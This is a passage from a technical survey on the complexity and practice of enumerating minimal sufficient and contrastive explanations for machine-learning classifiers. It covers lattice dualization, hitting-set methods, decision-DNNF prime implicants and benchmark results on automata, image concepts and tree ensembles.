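The algorithm still needs a frequent point to split on, but the guarantee is weaker than on plain subsets. If no point is comparable to more than about r others, some point occurs in at least a fraction of about 1/(r² log m) of the sets on one side, where m is the total number of sets. This fraction is small when r is large, although splitting on a point comparable to many others also removes many points at once. The resulting time bound is 2^(O(n^0.67 log³ m)) for n points. This is subexponential, but it grows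 quickly with n even when m is small, since n^0.67 is about 100 for n = 1,000.

Faster algorithms already existed for some distributive lattices. *An Algorithm for Dualization in Products of Lattices* (Elbassioni, 2002) gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for products of lattices of bounded width. The width of a lattice is the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable elements. A chain has width one, so the algorithm covers explanations with ranges.

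Defrain and Nourine showed that the simple method of listing the plain minimal sets, closing them and filtering the results also runs in quasi-polynomial time if every *independent* set of rules is small. A set of rules is independent if no rule's conclusion follows from the premises of the others. If there are n rules and no independent set has more than k of them, at most about n^k plain sets lead to each closed set. In the running example, which has one rule, the two plain sets {3,4} and {1,4} lead to the closed set {3,4}.

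This result also holds for rules with several premises. Among single-premise rules, the case k = 1 corresponds to *interval orders*, in which each point can be drawn as an interval on a line so that one point lies below another when its interval ends before the other's begins. By contrast, the earlier example with twenty pairs uᵢ and vᵢ corresponds to twenty rules of the form "uᵢ requires vᵢ". Because these rules are all independent, the example's plain list is much longer than its closed one.

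Elbassioni later found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every distributive lattice. The algorithm classifies a point as frequent in a family if it occurs in at least a fraction 1/χ of the sets, and as rare otherwise. The number χ is defined by (χ/2)^χ = v, where v is the number of edges times the number of listed sets.

In the first case, some listed set contains only points frequent in L, and some edge contains only points frequent in H. Every listed set shares a point with every edge, so this set and this edge share a point that is frequent in both L and H. Splitting on that point reduces the volume v by at least a fraction 1/χ in both subproblems.

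In the second case, every set in one of the families contains a rare point. Suppose the family is L. The algorithm then works with a group of points instead of a single one:

1. Remove rare points one at a time until between 1/χ and 2/χ of the listed sets have lost a point. Since each removed point is rare, the share cannot jump past this range.
2. Let S be the union of the listed sets that are still intact, and test for a missing set inside S.
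3. If there is none, any missing set X must avoid the part of some edge that lies inside S. For each edge, remove that part and everything that requires it, then search what is left.

The subproblems in step 3 are small because every listed set inside S must intersect the edge inside S. X cannot contain any of these sets, so the subproblems omit them and keep at most a fraction 2/χ of the list. The number of calls is at most v^χ. Since χ grows like log v / log log v, this matches the bound for Fredman and Khachiyan's Algorithm B on plain subsets. The number of points adds only a polynomial factor.

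Elbassioni applies the algorithm to a table of seven supermarket purchases, with the rules that butter requires bread, and cheese requires bread and milk. The task is to list the minimal allowed sets of goods that appear together in at most three purchases, which are {bread, butter} and {bread, milk}. The table supplies only the counts, and the rules determine which sets are allowed. The lattice is distributive because each rule has one premise. If the allowed sets were instead the table's own closed patterns, the lattice would not be guaranteed to be distributive.

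### The same problem on hypergraphs and graphs

Defrain, Nourine and Uno (2020), in *On the dualization in distributive lattices and related problems*, give two equivalent forms of the problem. In the first, the input is a hypergraph and an order that determines which of its points require which others. A set of points is allowed if it contains everything its points require, and the output is every minimal set among the allowed hitting sets. The edges can be arbitrary, because adding to an edge every point that requires one of its members does not change which allowed sets hit it.

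In the running example, feature 1 requires feature 3, so the edge {2,3} grows to {1,2,3}, which contains {1,3} and is therefore redundant. The other three edges stay the same, and the minimal allowed sets that hit them are again {3,4} and {1,2,3}.

The second form uses *dominating sets*. A set of vertices dominates a graph if every vertex is in the set or adjacent to a member of it. The hypergraph is turned into a graph with one vertex for each point and one for each hyperedge, and each point is joined to the hyperedges that contain it. A few extra connections ensure that the points are also dominated. The task is to list the minimal dominating sets that respect the order.

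In this form, an order can make an easy problem much harder. The vertices of a *split graph* divide into a group that are all joined to one another and a group with no connections among themselves. An algorithm can list the minimal dominating sets of a split graph with linear delay. Once there is an order on the vertices, listing the minimal allowed dominating sets can be as hard as dualization on any distributive lattice. Defrain and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the order compares two vertices only when one's neighbourhood contains the other's. If the vertex with the larger neighbourhood must also be the higher one, polynomial delay is possible again. An analyst therefore can't assume that an easy hypergraph stays easy when rules are added between its points.

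### Constraints can make a single explanation expensive

Constraints can change the lattice, and they can also make it harder to check a single explanation. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a given sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation is Π₂ᵖ-complete in general. Π₂ᵖ is one level above coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, and coNP contains the ordinary sufficiency test. The program has to rule out every set with greater coverage, and checking whether each one is sufficient is itself hard.

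Single-premise rules avoid this extra work. To check that a closed sufficient set is minimal, a program removes, one at a time, each feature that no other feature in the set requires, and tests whether the remaining features are sufficient. (Features that require each other count as one.) For {1,2,3}, this means testing {2,3} and {1,3}, neither of which is sufficient. The check takes at most one sufficiency test per feature.

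Cooper and Amgoud's proposed remedy for the general case is to check explanations only against a sample of inputs. With n features and m sampled inputs, testing sufficiency takes time proportional to mn, and finding one coverage-based explanation takes time proportional to m²n². However, the results may be wrong for inputs outside the sample. They use the same four-feature model, without the rule, and a sample of six inputs:

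| Input | Output | Features that agree with 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 1 | {3,4} |
| 1111 | 1 | {1,2,3,4} |
| 1101 | 1 | {1,2,4} |
| 0100 | 0 | {2} |
| 0101 | 0 | {2,4} |
| 0110 | 0 | {2,3} |

For the instance 1111, the minimal sufficient sets relative to this sample are {1} and {3,4}. The set {1} qualifies only because the sample has no input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, such as 1000, for which the model outputs 0.

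Sampling makes each test fast, but the listing problem can still be hard. The last column of the table turns the sample into positive and negative examples for minimal hypotheses. The minimal hypotheses here are {3,4} and {1,2,4}, which are the closures of {3,4} and {1}. Any such table of examples can arise from a sample if the instance is one of the inputs. Listing all the coverage-based explanations for a sample, one for each distinct coverage, is therefore as hard as listing minimal hypotheses. No output-polynomial algorithm can do it for every sample unless P = NP. Without the coverage condition, the problem is an ordinary hitting-set problem. Each sampled input of another class gives one edge, which consists of the features in which that input differs from the instance. Algorithm B then lists all the minimal sets in quasi-polynomial time.

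## Listing the sets directly from the model

For most models, nobody knows the minimal contrastive sets in advance, so a program has to find them by testing the model. The usual approach is to list the minimal sufficient sets and minimal contrastive sets together, and use both lists to choose the next set to test.

### Building both lists at once

The procedure works as follows:

1. Start with two empty lists, one for minimal sufficient sets and one for minimal contrastive sets.
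2. Look for a set X of features that hits every contrastive set found so far and contains no sufficient set found so far. If there is no such X, stop.
3. Test whether X is sufficient.
4. If it is, shrink X to a minimal sufficient set with the deletion procedure and add the result to the first list.
5. If it is not, the features outside X form a contrastive set. Shrink that set to a minimal contrastive set and add the result to the second list.
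6. Go back to step 2.

A SAT solver carries out step 2. Its formula has one variable per feature, which is true when the feature belongs to X. A known contrastive set {1,3} adds the clause "1 or 3", and a known sufficient set {1,2} adds the clause "not 1 or not 2". The formula describes only the two lists, so the solver does not have to analyze the model.

Every round finds a new set. If X is sufficient, the minimal sufficient set found inside it is new because X contains no listed set. If X is not sufficient, the contrastive set found is new because it shares no feature with X, whereas every contrastive set on the list shares at least one.

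When the solver finds no X, both lists are complete. A missing minimal sufficient set would be a valid X, since it hits every contrastive set and contains no other sufficient set. If a minimal contrastive set Y were missing, the features outside Y would be a valid X. Those features are not sufficient, so they contain no sufficient set, and they hit every listed contrastive set because no listed set lies inside Y.

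Canizales and colleagues call this procedure XpEnum and credit it to the 2020 paper that established the hitting-set duality for explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues compare it to MARCO, an earlier algorithm for analysing sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once. In their version, the solver proposes only *minimal* hitting sets of the known contrastive sets. A proposal that passes the test needs no shrinking, because removing any feature would leave a known contrastive set unhit.

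Step 2 is also a duality test, with the known contrastive sets as edges and the known sufficient sets as the list to check. Fredman and Khachiyan's Algorithm B could therefore replace the SAT solver. The search would then take quasi-polynomial time in the combined size of both lists, plus the time for the sufficiency tests, which depends on the model.

### A run on the four-feature example

In the running example, the model outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄), and the instance is 1111. One possible run, with minimal hitting sets as proposals, goes like this:

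| Round | Proposed set X | Sufficient? | Set added | Sufficiency tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | no | contrastive {2,4} | 5 |
| 2 | {2} | no | contrastive {1,4} | 4 |
| 3 | {4} | no | contrastive {2,3} | 4 |
| 4 | {1,2} | yes | sufficient {1,2} | 1 |
| 5 | {2,4} | no | contrastive {1,3} | 3 |
| 6 | {3,4} | yes | sufficient {3,4} | 1 |
| 7 | none left | | | 0 |

In round 2, for example, the test shows that {2} is not sufficient, so {1,3,4} is contrastive. The program then tries to remove each feature in turn. It keeps feature 1 because {3,4} is not contrastive, since the other features, {1,2}, are sufficient. It can remove feature 3 but not feature 4, which leaves {1,4}.

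The run takes seven solver calls and eighteen sufficiency tests. Testing all sixteen subsets would have been quicker here, but a model with forty features has about a trillion subsets. In general, if the two lists contain k sets in total and the model has m features, the procedure makes k + 1 solver calls and at most k(m + 1) tests.

The program can avoid some of these tests. The features on which a counterexample to the sufficiency of X differs from the instance form a contrastive set, so the program can start shrinking from that set instead of from everything outside X. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also propose testing every feature at the start to see whether changing it alone can alter the output. Each feature that passes this test is a minimal contrastive set by itself, and the solver can use these sets from the first round.

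### When the other list is much longer

The number of rounds depends on the combined length of the two lists, even if the user wants only one of them. Suppose the running example had twenty pairs of features instead of two, so that the output is 1 when both features of at least one pair are 1. If all forty features are 1, the twenty pairs are the minimal sufficient sets. Changing the output requires setting at least one feature in every pair to 0, so each minimal contrastive set contains one feature from each pair, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets. The procedure needs 1,048,596 rounds to finish, or about twelve days at one second per round.

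The twenty sets the user wants may come last. As long as some contrastive set Y is missing from the list, the twenty features outside Y hit all the other contrastive sets and contain no complete pair. The solver can therefore keep proposing insufficient sets until it has listed all the contrastive sets.

Proposing minimal hitting sets makes the program more likely to find its first sufficient set late, because the early proposals are small and small sets are rarely sufficient. Each feature in a minimal hitting set must hit a contrastive set that no other feature in the hitting set hits, so the program cannot propose a sufficient set of thirty features until it has found at least thirty contrastive sets. Canizales and colleagues ran into this problem with LEACE, which erases concepts from an image's representation and needs a lot of computation for each combination of concepts. XpEnum found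 contrastive sets but ran out of time before finding a sufficient one.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues' program can also swap the roles of the two lists. It then proposes minimal hitting sets of the known *sufficient* sets and tests whether they are contrastive. In the example with twenty pairs, each early proposal contains one feature from every known pair. The features outside the proposal include all the unknown pairs, so they are sufficient, and shrinking them gives a new pair. The program therefore finds all twenty minimal sufficient sets in the first twenty rounds. In the four-feature example, the swapped version finds both sufficient sets first and uses thirteen tests instead of eighteen.

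The program can also keep the original roles but always propose a *smallest* hitting set, which takes a more powerful solver. Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest this because it guarantees that the first sufficient set found is as small as possible. It also limits the number of rounds needed to find the twenty pairs. Until the program has found every pair, some valid proposal has at most two features, so the one it makes does too. Forty features form only 821 such sets, and the program never proposes the same set twice, so it finds all twenty pairs within 821 rounds.

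Neither strategy works for every model. Marques-Silva and colleagues built monotone classifiers from logical formulas. Each variable in the formula gives one sufficient pair, and any other minimal sufficient set is an assignment that satisfies the formula. If the program exchanges the roles, it finds the pairs first, but may then try almost every assignment before finding one that satisfies the formula.

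Even if the program finds the twenty pairs first, it must continue if it has to prove that the list is complete. Suppose it has confirmed every contrastive set except Y. A second model could match the first on every input except the one where the features in Y are 0 and all the others are 1, where the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The twenty features outside Y are then a 21st minimal sufficient set for the second model, and only a test of that exact set distinguishes the two models. The same holds for every other contrastive set, so any program that relies only on sufficiency tests needs over a million tests to rule out a 21st set.

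A person who reads the formula can see at once that there are only twenty sets. A program has to use the model's internal structure to do the same.

### Models as circuits

Darwiche and Hirth report that researchers have compiled some classifiers, including Bayesian networks with discrete features and some types of neural network, into Boolean circuits that make the same decisions. One useful kind of circuit is the *decision-DNNF* (short for decision decomposable negation normal form). Its leaves are constants or single feature values, and it has two kinds of internal node:

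- A *decision node* checks one feature and passes control to one child if the feature is 0 and to the other if it is 1.
- An *and-node* outputs 1 when all its children do, and no two of its children may depend on the same feature.

Parts of the circuit can share a subcircuit. A decision tree over yes/no features is a decision-DNNF without and-nodes or sharing. An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) allows sharing but checks the features in the same order on every path.

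Sharing nodes can save a lot of space. An OBDD for the twenty pairs needs only forty decision nodes. It checks the two features of the first pair, outputs 1 if both are 1, and otherwise moves on to the next pair. A decision tree for the same model needs over a million leaves with output 0, because each of those leaves gives at most one minimal contrastive set.

Testing whether a set of features is sufficient takes linear time on a decision-DNNF, but compiling the model into one can be slow. Checking whether a decision-DNNF can ever output 1 also takes linear time, so a compiler that handled every formula in polynomial time would make 3SAT solvable in polynomial time.

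### Listing every prime implicant

A *prime implicant* of a model is a minimal combination of feature values that forces the output to be 1. The definition does not refer to any particular input. For an input with output 1, the minimal sufficient sets correspond to the prime implicants that match the input's own values. (For an input with output 0, the same is true of the combinations that force 0.)

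Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have a high grade average, have work experience, or have applied before. Admission has three prime implicants:

- passed the exam, has applied before
- passed the exam, high grade average
- passed the exam, has work experience

Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grade average is not high. The first and third combinations match him. Susan passed the exam and has a high average, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience, so only the second matches her.

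Some functions of n features have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants, which for large n is more than the number of possible inputs. Nevertheless, in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, Alexis de Colnet and Pierre Marquis prove that an algorithm can list all the prime implicants of a decision-DNNF circuit in incremental polynomial time.

A simpler version of their method computes a list for every node, starting at the leaves. At an and-node, it combines each prime implicant of one child with each prime implicant of the other. At a decision node for feature x, let f₀ be the function below the 0 branch and f₁ the function below the 1 branch. The node's prime implicants are of three types:

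- "x = 0" together with a prime implicant of f₀ that does not also force f₁ to be 1
- "x = 1" together with a prime implicant of f₁ that does not also force f₀ to be 1
- a prime implicant of "f₀ and f₁", which does not mention x

No node has more prime implicants than the whole circuit, because each prime implicant of f₀ leads to a different prime implicant of the node above. If it also forces f₁ to be 1, it stays the same, and otherwise it gains "x = 0". The same holds for f₁, with "x = 1". The method therefore avoids the oversized intermediate lists that slow down Berge multiplication, and it runs in output-polynomial time.

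This version may deliver all its results at the end. To produce them one at a time, de Colnet and Marquis work down from the top of the circuit. Their algorithm uses the prime implicants found so far to work out the corresponding lists for the top node's two children, then recursively checks whether each list is complete. If a node's list is incomplete, it finds a missing prime implicant there. It then moves back up the circuit, adding feature values where necessary, until it has a missing prime implicant of the whole model. It fully checks each shared subcircuit only once.

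In the twenty-pair example, the bottom-up method returns exactly the twenty pairs, and no node's list has more than 21 entries. All twenty pairs match the input in which every feature is 1, so they are the complete list of minimal sufficient sets for that input. The method does not have to compute the million contrastive sets.

The same approach works whenever a decision-DNNF computes a monotone function of yes/no features and the output is 1. Prime implicants of a monotone function only require features to be 1. To explain a particular input, the program takes the features that are 0 in that input, sets them to 0 throughout the circuit, and lists all the remaining prime implicants.

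### Listing only those that match one input

Without monotonicity, one can find the minimal sufficient sets for one input by listing every prime implicant and keeping those that match the input, but nearly all of them may fail to match. Restricting the bottom-up method to matching combinations can still produce a list at some node that is much longer than the final list.

De Colnet and Marquis show this with a small circuit in which a node has two matching prime implicants and the node above it has only one. The effect can be far greater. Take twenty pairs of features and one more feature x:

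- If x = 1, the output is 1 only when all forty paired features are 1.
- If x = 0, the output is 1 when every pair contains at least one 1.

For the input in which all 41 features are 1, the only minimal sufficient set consists of the forty paired features. The function below the 0 branch, however, has over a million minimal sufficient sets, one for each way of choosing a feature from every pair. The list of all prime implicants includes each of these sets combined with "x = 0". The given input has x = 1, so none of those combinations matches it, and the program did not need to compute them.

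This shows only that one method is slow. The evidence that no output-polynomial method exists comes from a reduction. Given any hypergraph, de Colnet and Marquis build a model with one yes/no feature per point. For each edge, the model outputs 0 on the input that sets the features for that edge's points to 0 and all other features to 1. It outputs 1 on all remaining inputs.

For the input in which every feature is 1, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it rules out all the inputs with output 0. Fixing a feature at 1 rules out the inputs that correspond to edges containing it. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the hypergraph, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

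For example, with the edges {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, the model outputs 0 only on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. The minimal sufficient sets for 1111 are again {1,2} and {3,4}. The model outputs 1 on 0000 but 0 on 0101, so it is not monotone and the method for monotone functions does not apply.

A program can write the model as a decision tree or an OBDD in polynomial time, so listing the minimal sufficient sets for either kind of model is at least as hard as listing minimal hitting sets.

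### What the evidence rests on

The reduction depends on the assumption that no output-polynomial algorithm lists the minimal hitting sets of every hypergraph. P ≠ NP is not known to imply this assumption. When de Colnet and Marquis published their result, the main evidence for it was that decades of research had not produced such an algorithm.

The 2026 lower bounds provide a better reason. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that their result extends to every listing problem at least as hard as listing minimal hitting sets, and they cite de Colnet and Marquis's paper as an example from AI. Their result assumes ETH, which has been refuted, so Brunner and colleagues recommend assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) instead. Under SH, no output-polynomial algorithm works for all OBDDs or all decision-DNNFs, just as none works for all decision trees.

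The more precise bound under SH carries over too, because the decision tree in the reduction is only polynomially larger than the hypergraph.

The quasi-polynomial guarantee for decision trees depends on first computing all the contrastive sets. A small OBDD can have exponentially many, as the twenty pairs show, so OBDDs and decision-DNNFs may be harder than decision trees. De Colnet and Marquis leave open whether a stronger hardness result holds.

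The lower bound also limits what compilation can achieve. Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as the statement that at least one of its minimal sufficient sets holds, and they prove that its prime implicants are exactly those sets. Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. If the complete reason can be written as a small decision-DNNF, de Colnet and Marquis's algorithm can list the sets from it in incremental polynomial time. Under SH, no polynomial-time program can write the complete reason as a decision-DNNF for every decision tree and input, because running the algorithm on its output would contradict the lower bound.

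Fixing the input does make another question easier, namely whether the features in a set Y can force the output to be 1 regardless of the other features' values. For a given input, one sufficiency test of Y gives the answer. De Colnet and Marquis prove that if the values of the features in Y can be chosen freely, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question for every decision tree unless P = NP. They build a tree that uses extra features to select one clause of a formula and then checks that clause. Values for the formula's variables force the output to be 1 only if they satisfy every clause, because the extra features could select any of them.

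## How many sets there are and how long listing takes in practice

In published experiments, programs list every minimal sufficient set within minutes for small decision trees and for many finite automata. On random forests, they often run out of time even when listing only the contrastive sets. A run can stop early because each test of the model takes too long, there are too many sets to print, or the program runs out of memory. Time usually runs out before memory does, and whether the cause is slow tests or long lists depends on the model.

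### Finite automata

Cuartas Granada and colleagues ran the joint procedure, which builds the lists of sufficient and contrastive sets together, on decisions made by finite automata. The features are the letters of the input word, and each run had ten minutes and 16 GB of memory. They used four groups of problems:

- *Network traffic.* One automaton with 30,590 states looks for 98 signatures of malicious file transfers in words of up to 2,557 characters.
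- *Random patterns.* Each of 64 automata accepts any word that contains one of its random patterns. The words have 100 to 1,000 letters.
- *DNA.* The words are 810 real sequences of up to 2,000 letters, each with a known motif.
- *Mazes.* Each word is a path through one of 861 mazes, with one to five wrong moves that make the automaton reject it.

On average, a decision had 50 minimal sufficient sets of 11 letters each and 255 minimal contrastive sets of 15 letters each. The runs that finished took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the version of the procedure. Cuartas Granada and colleagues do not report what share of all runs finished, but about 1,000 of the maze problems reached the time limit, which is a little under a quarter of them, given five rejected paths per maze.

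The rejected words in the random-pattern group show how long the lists can get. A long word that lacks a pattern can often be made to contain it by changing letters in any one of many separate places. Contrastive sets from separate places share no letters, so each additional place multiplies the number of minimal sufficient sets, as in the model that requires a 1 in each of twenty pairs. The unfinished runs had found an average of about 52,000 minimal sufficient sets and 540 minimal contrastive sets when they reached the limit. They found nearly 90 sets per second, so slow tests don't explain why they didn't finish.

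In those runs, the program proposed hitting sets of the known contrastive sets. When it swapped the roles of the two lists, it found an average of only 254 minimal sufficient sets and one minimal contrastive set before the limit. Swapping helps when there are few sufficient sets and very many contrastive sets. Here there were far more sufficient sets, and swapping made the program about 200 times slower at finding them, probably because it had to shrink each one letter by letter, while the original version can confirm a correct proposal with one test. However, swapping was faster on the hardest mazes and the hardest accepted words.

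The shortcut of testing each letter on its own at the start helped greatly with network traffic but not with mazes.

### Concepts in vision models

Canizales and colleagues listed explanations for image classifiers, using 150 to 300 concepts as features instead of pixels. They limited the joint procedure to 250 rounds per image, so its lists can be incomplete. A second program then tested each set found for an image on the other images in the same group, and shrank it where necessary. The table shows the average number of sufficient sets per image for ResNet18 and VGG19 networks, with the erasure method that Canizales and colleagues propose.

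| Network and group of images | Concepts | First search | After checking sets from other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars classified correctly | 300 | 43 | 548 |
| ResNet18, trucks misclassified | 300 | 29 | 88 |
| VGG19, cats classified correctly | 200 | 63 | 714 |
| VGG19, lakes misclassified as pasture | 200 | 195 | 10,234 |

For the lake images, the first search found an average of 195 sufficient and 52 contrastive sets, or 247 in total. Each round adds one set, so nearly all of these runs must have stopped at the limit of 250 rounds. The second program's longer lists may also be incomplete, because that program starts only from sets that the first search found for at least one image. The numbers also depend on how the program erases a concept. With another erasure method, SPLiCE, the average for the car images after the second step was 92 instead of 548.

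The first search took five to ten minutes for 700 images, or less than a second per image. The second step, using the same erasure method, averaged five hours, or about 26 seconds per image. Both figures depend on the assumption that masking is monotone.

Testing time matters much more with LEACE, the slow erasure method. The joint procedure often exceeded its ten-hour limit when using it. The second program could also exceed the graphics processor's 40 GB of memory, because it had thousands of candidate sets to check.

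These lists come closer to a full list for a neural network than any others in the experiments described here. De Palma and colleagues work with the actual input features, as do Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, but both groups look for only one set per input.

### Decision trees and random forests

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) compares two programs on 20 datasets, with 100 inputs from each. One is PyXAI, an existing tool based on SAT solvers. The other is new and uses answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver lists all the solutions to a collection of logical rules. The trees had a maximum depth of 6, the forests had 100 trees, and each input had a time limit of 100 seconds.

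| Task | Inputs finished by PyXAI | Inputs finished by the ASP program |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree: list all minimal sufficient sets | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest: find one minimal sufficient set | 100% | 57.7% |
| Random forest: list all minimal contrastive sets | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| Random forest: list all majority explanations | 0.4% | 6.4% |

A majority explanation is a minimal set of features which guarantees that the same trees, more than half of the forest, vote for the class whatever values the other features take. It is always sufficient, but it may contain features that an ordinary minimal sufficient set does not need. Takemura and colleagues report no results for listing all of a forest's ordinary minimal sufficient sets.

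For forests, listing majority explanations and listing contrastive sets seem to fail for different reasons. The main obstacle for majority explanations is their number. Testing whether a set guarantees a majority takes only one pass over each tree, but on the inputs that the ASP program finished, the average number of explanations ranged from 1,392 to 133,278, depending on the dataset. For contrastive sets, PyXAI's averages ranged from only 2 to 179, yet it failed to finish more than half the inputs. Slow tests are a more likely explanation for these failures, because testing a forest is coNP-complete, although the unfinished inputs may also have longer lists.

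The lists of majority explanations are long partly because these programs count each condition in the trees, such as "age ≤ 40", as a separate feature. A dataset with few columns can therefore produce hundreds of features. On the Titanic dataset, the average majority explanation contained 213 conditions.

The ASP program can also need a lot of memory, because the solver writes out every instance of every rule before the search begins. Takemura and colleagues report that the memory needed can grow exponentially, and they name this as one of the program's two main bottlenecks.

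The perfect score for single trees is partly due to the depth limit. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so a decision has at most 63 minimal contrastive sets, each with at most six conditions. In 2021, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* reported a larger tree whose output for one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient sets. A program that printed a million of them per second would take five and a half days, and storing them with one bit per pixel would take about 47 terabytes. Testing a set on a decision tree is fast, so listing them all is impractical only because there are so many.

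### Boosted trees

In 2023, Yu and colleagues listed all the minimal sufficient sets of boosted-tree models for every test input in eleven datasets, none with more than 15 features. The models had 25 trees of depth 3 per class, and the listing program had 8 GB of memory.

Listing was much harder for images. Yu and colleagues tried three image tasks, two with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays, and chose 15 test images for each. They obtained full lists only after shrinking the images from 28 × 28 pixels (784 features) to 10 × 10 (100 features). Even then, feature attributions computed from the sets found in the first twenty minutes differed from the exact ones, so at least some of the lists took longer than that. For the full-size images, they stopped the program after two hours and used the incomplete lists.

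They also explained logistic regression models, with 13 and 16 features, that predict whether a change to a program will introduce a defect. Listing every minimal set took less than a second per input. The contrast with boosted trees fits the theory, since listing has polynomial delay for linear models such as logistic regression.

In newer experiments on boosted trees, Takemura and colleagues looked for only one explanation per input. They also used a stricter condition, in which the program finds each tree's worst score separately and adds the scores. PyXAI found such an explanation for every input, and the ASP program found one for 20.8 percent of inputs.

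### Hitting-set programs

Once the contrastive sets are known, only the search for hitting sets remains. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) tested six programs on this search. Some of the 3,014 hypergraphs used were random, and the rest came from areas such as databases, cell biology, circuits and board games. Each program had 1,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory per hypergraph, and a hypergraph counted as solved only if the program listed all its minimal hitting sets.

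Kabir and Meel's own program, MinHit-ASP, turns each edge into a rule that requires at least one of its points, and an ASP solver then lists the minimal solutions. It solved 1,948 hypergraphs, or 65 percent. Hitman, which uses SAT solvers, solved 1,846, and a simpler SAT method solved 1,735. SHD, Murakami and Uno's program, solved the fewest, at 633. About a third of the hypergraphs were not solved by any of the six programs.

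| Number of edges | Hypergraphs | Solved by MinHit-ASP | Solved by SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 323 | 98% | 19% |
| 100 to 999 | 1,312 | 37% | 21% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 595 | 90% | 44% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 524 | 94% | 3% |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 187 | 59% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 or more | 73 | 14% | 5% |

Kabir and Meel conclude that MinHit-ASP struggles as the number of edges grows, but the percentages show no steady decline. It solved a far larger share of the hypergraphs with tens of thousands of edges than of those with a few hundred. The size of the edges is a better guide. MinHit-ASP solved 87 percent of the hypergraphs whose edges had 10 to 99 points on average, and only 32 percent of those with averages from 100 to 999. This agrees with the theory, in which small edges guarantee a fast algorithm and a large number of edges does not rule one out. (The size figures need some caution.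 Kabir and Meel state that no hypergraph has more than 1,973,734 edges, but their own breakdown includes four with at least ten million.)

SHD's poor result conflicts with the reputation of Murakami and Uno's depth-first search as the fastest method on most instances. Hörmann bases that judgement on a 2017 comparison by Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, and notes that database analysis tools use the algorithm. That comparison predates MinHit-ASP, and the ranking can also depend on which hypergraphs are tested. For example, SHD solved four of the five hypergraphs with the largest average edge size, while MinHit-ASP solved none. Kabir and Meel's scoring also gives no credit for partial lists, although every set a depth-first search prints is final. An analyst with an unfamiliar hypergraph would do well to try both kinds of program.

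Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms were not among the six. In the five studies that Elbassioni cites, they ran much faster than their proven time bounds, especially Algorithm A, but those bounds are easy to beat. If the edges and hitting sets have a combined size of about a million, any run that finishes beats the bounds, which, ignoring constants, are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps for Algorithm A and nearly 10²⁸ for Algorithm B.

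Algorithms that beat these bounds are also not necessarily faster than other methods. *Experimental algorithms for the dualization problem* (2025) reports that a simple search for a missing hitting set was faster than every other method it timed, including one it calls Algorithm A.

### Which inputs the averages include

Most of the averages for trees and forests cover only the inputs that a program finished, which makes the lists look shorter than they are. The maze experiments show how large this effect can be. In one variant, Cuartas Granada and colleagues let any non-empty string replace a letter. The finished runs of the version that proposes sufficient sets averaged 586 minimal contrastive sets, while those of the version that proposes contrastive sets instead averaged 3,340. The complete list for a given path is the same in both versions, so the averages can differ only because they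 finished different paths.

The same problem affects comparisons between tools. For forests trained on the "breast" dataset, Takemura and colleagues report an average of 28 majority explanations with PyXAI and 48,203 with the ASP program. They warn that the two programs may have finished on different inputs, so these averages are weak evidence about a typical input.

Researchers also tend to choose problems that their programs can finish. A study that compares approximate attributions with exact ones needs the full list for every test input, which rules out the hardest inputs. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) also used images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with models of 25 to 40 trees per class, because exact values for the 28 × 28 images had proved hard to compute. Success on the smaller images is therefore weak evidence about the original images, which have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible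 feature sets rather than 2¹⁰⁰.

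## What to compute when the full list is out of reach

Even when a program cannot finish listing the minimal sufficient sets, it can often answer the question the list was needed for. Many of these questions are about a single feature. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every minimal sufficient set contains it, and *relevant* if at least one does.

### Is a feature in every set?

We can test whether a feature is necessary by varying it while holding all the others at their values in the instance. If the output can change, the other features are not sufficient, so every sufficient set must include the tested feature. Otherwise, the other features are sufficient and contain a minimal sufficient set.

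In the running example, the output is 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). For the instance 1111, changing any single feature leaves the output at 1, so no feature is necessary. For 1110, changing either feature 1 or feature 2 alone makes the output 0, so both are necessary, while features 3 and 4 are not.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, point out that this test needs only one evaluation of the model per value of the feature. It is therefore fast even for neural networks, although testing sufficiency in general is coNP-complete for them. A continuous feature has too many values to try, but a decision tree only compares it with a few thresholds, so it is enough to try one value from each interval between them. For a decision tree, Capdevielle and Cifuentes find all the necessary features in linear time.

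These tests can sometimes produce the full list. If the necessary features are together sufficient, they form the only minimal sufficient set. For the input 1110, features 1 and 2 are necessary and {1,2} is sufficient, so {1,2} is the only set on the list. Checking this takes one necessity test per feature and one sufficiency test.

The results are easy to misread. For 1111, no feature is necessary, but each belongs to one of the two minimal sufficient sets. Changing two necessary features together can also leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a model that outputs 1 when z is 1 and x equals y. If all three are 1, each is necessary, but changing x and y together leaves the output at 1.

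### Is it in at least one?

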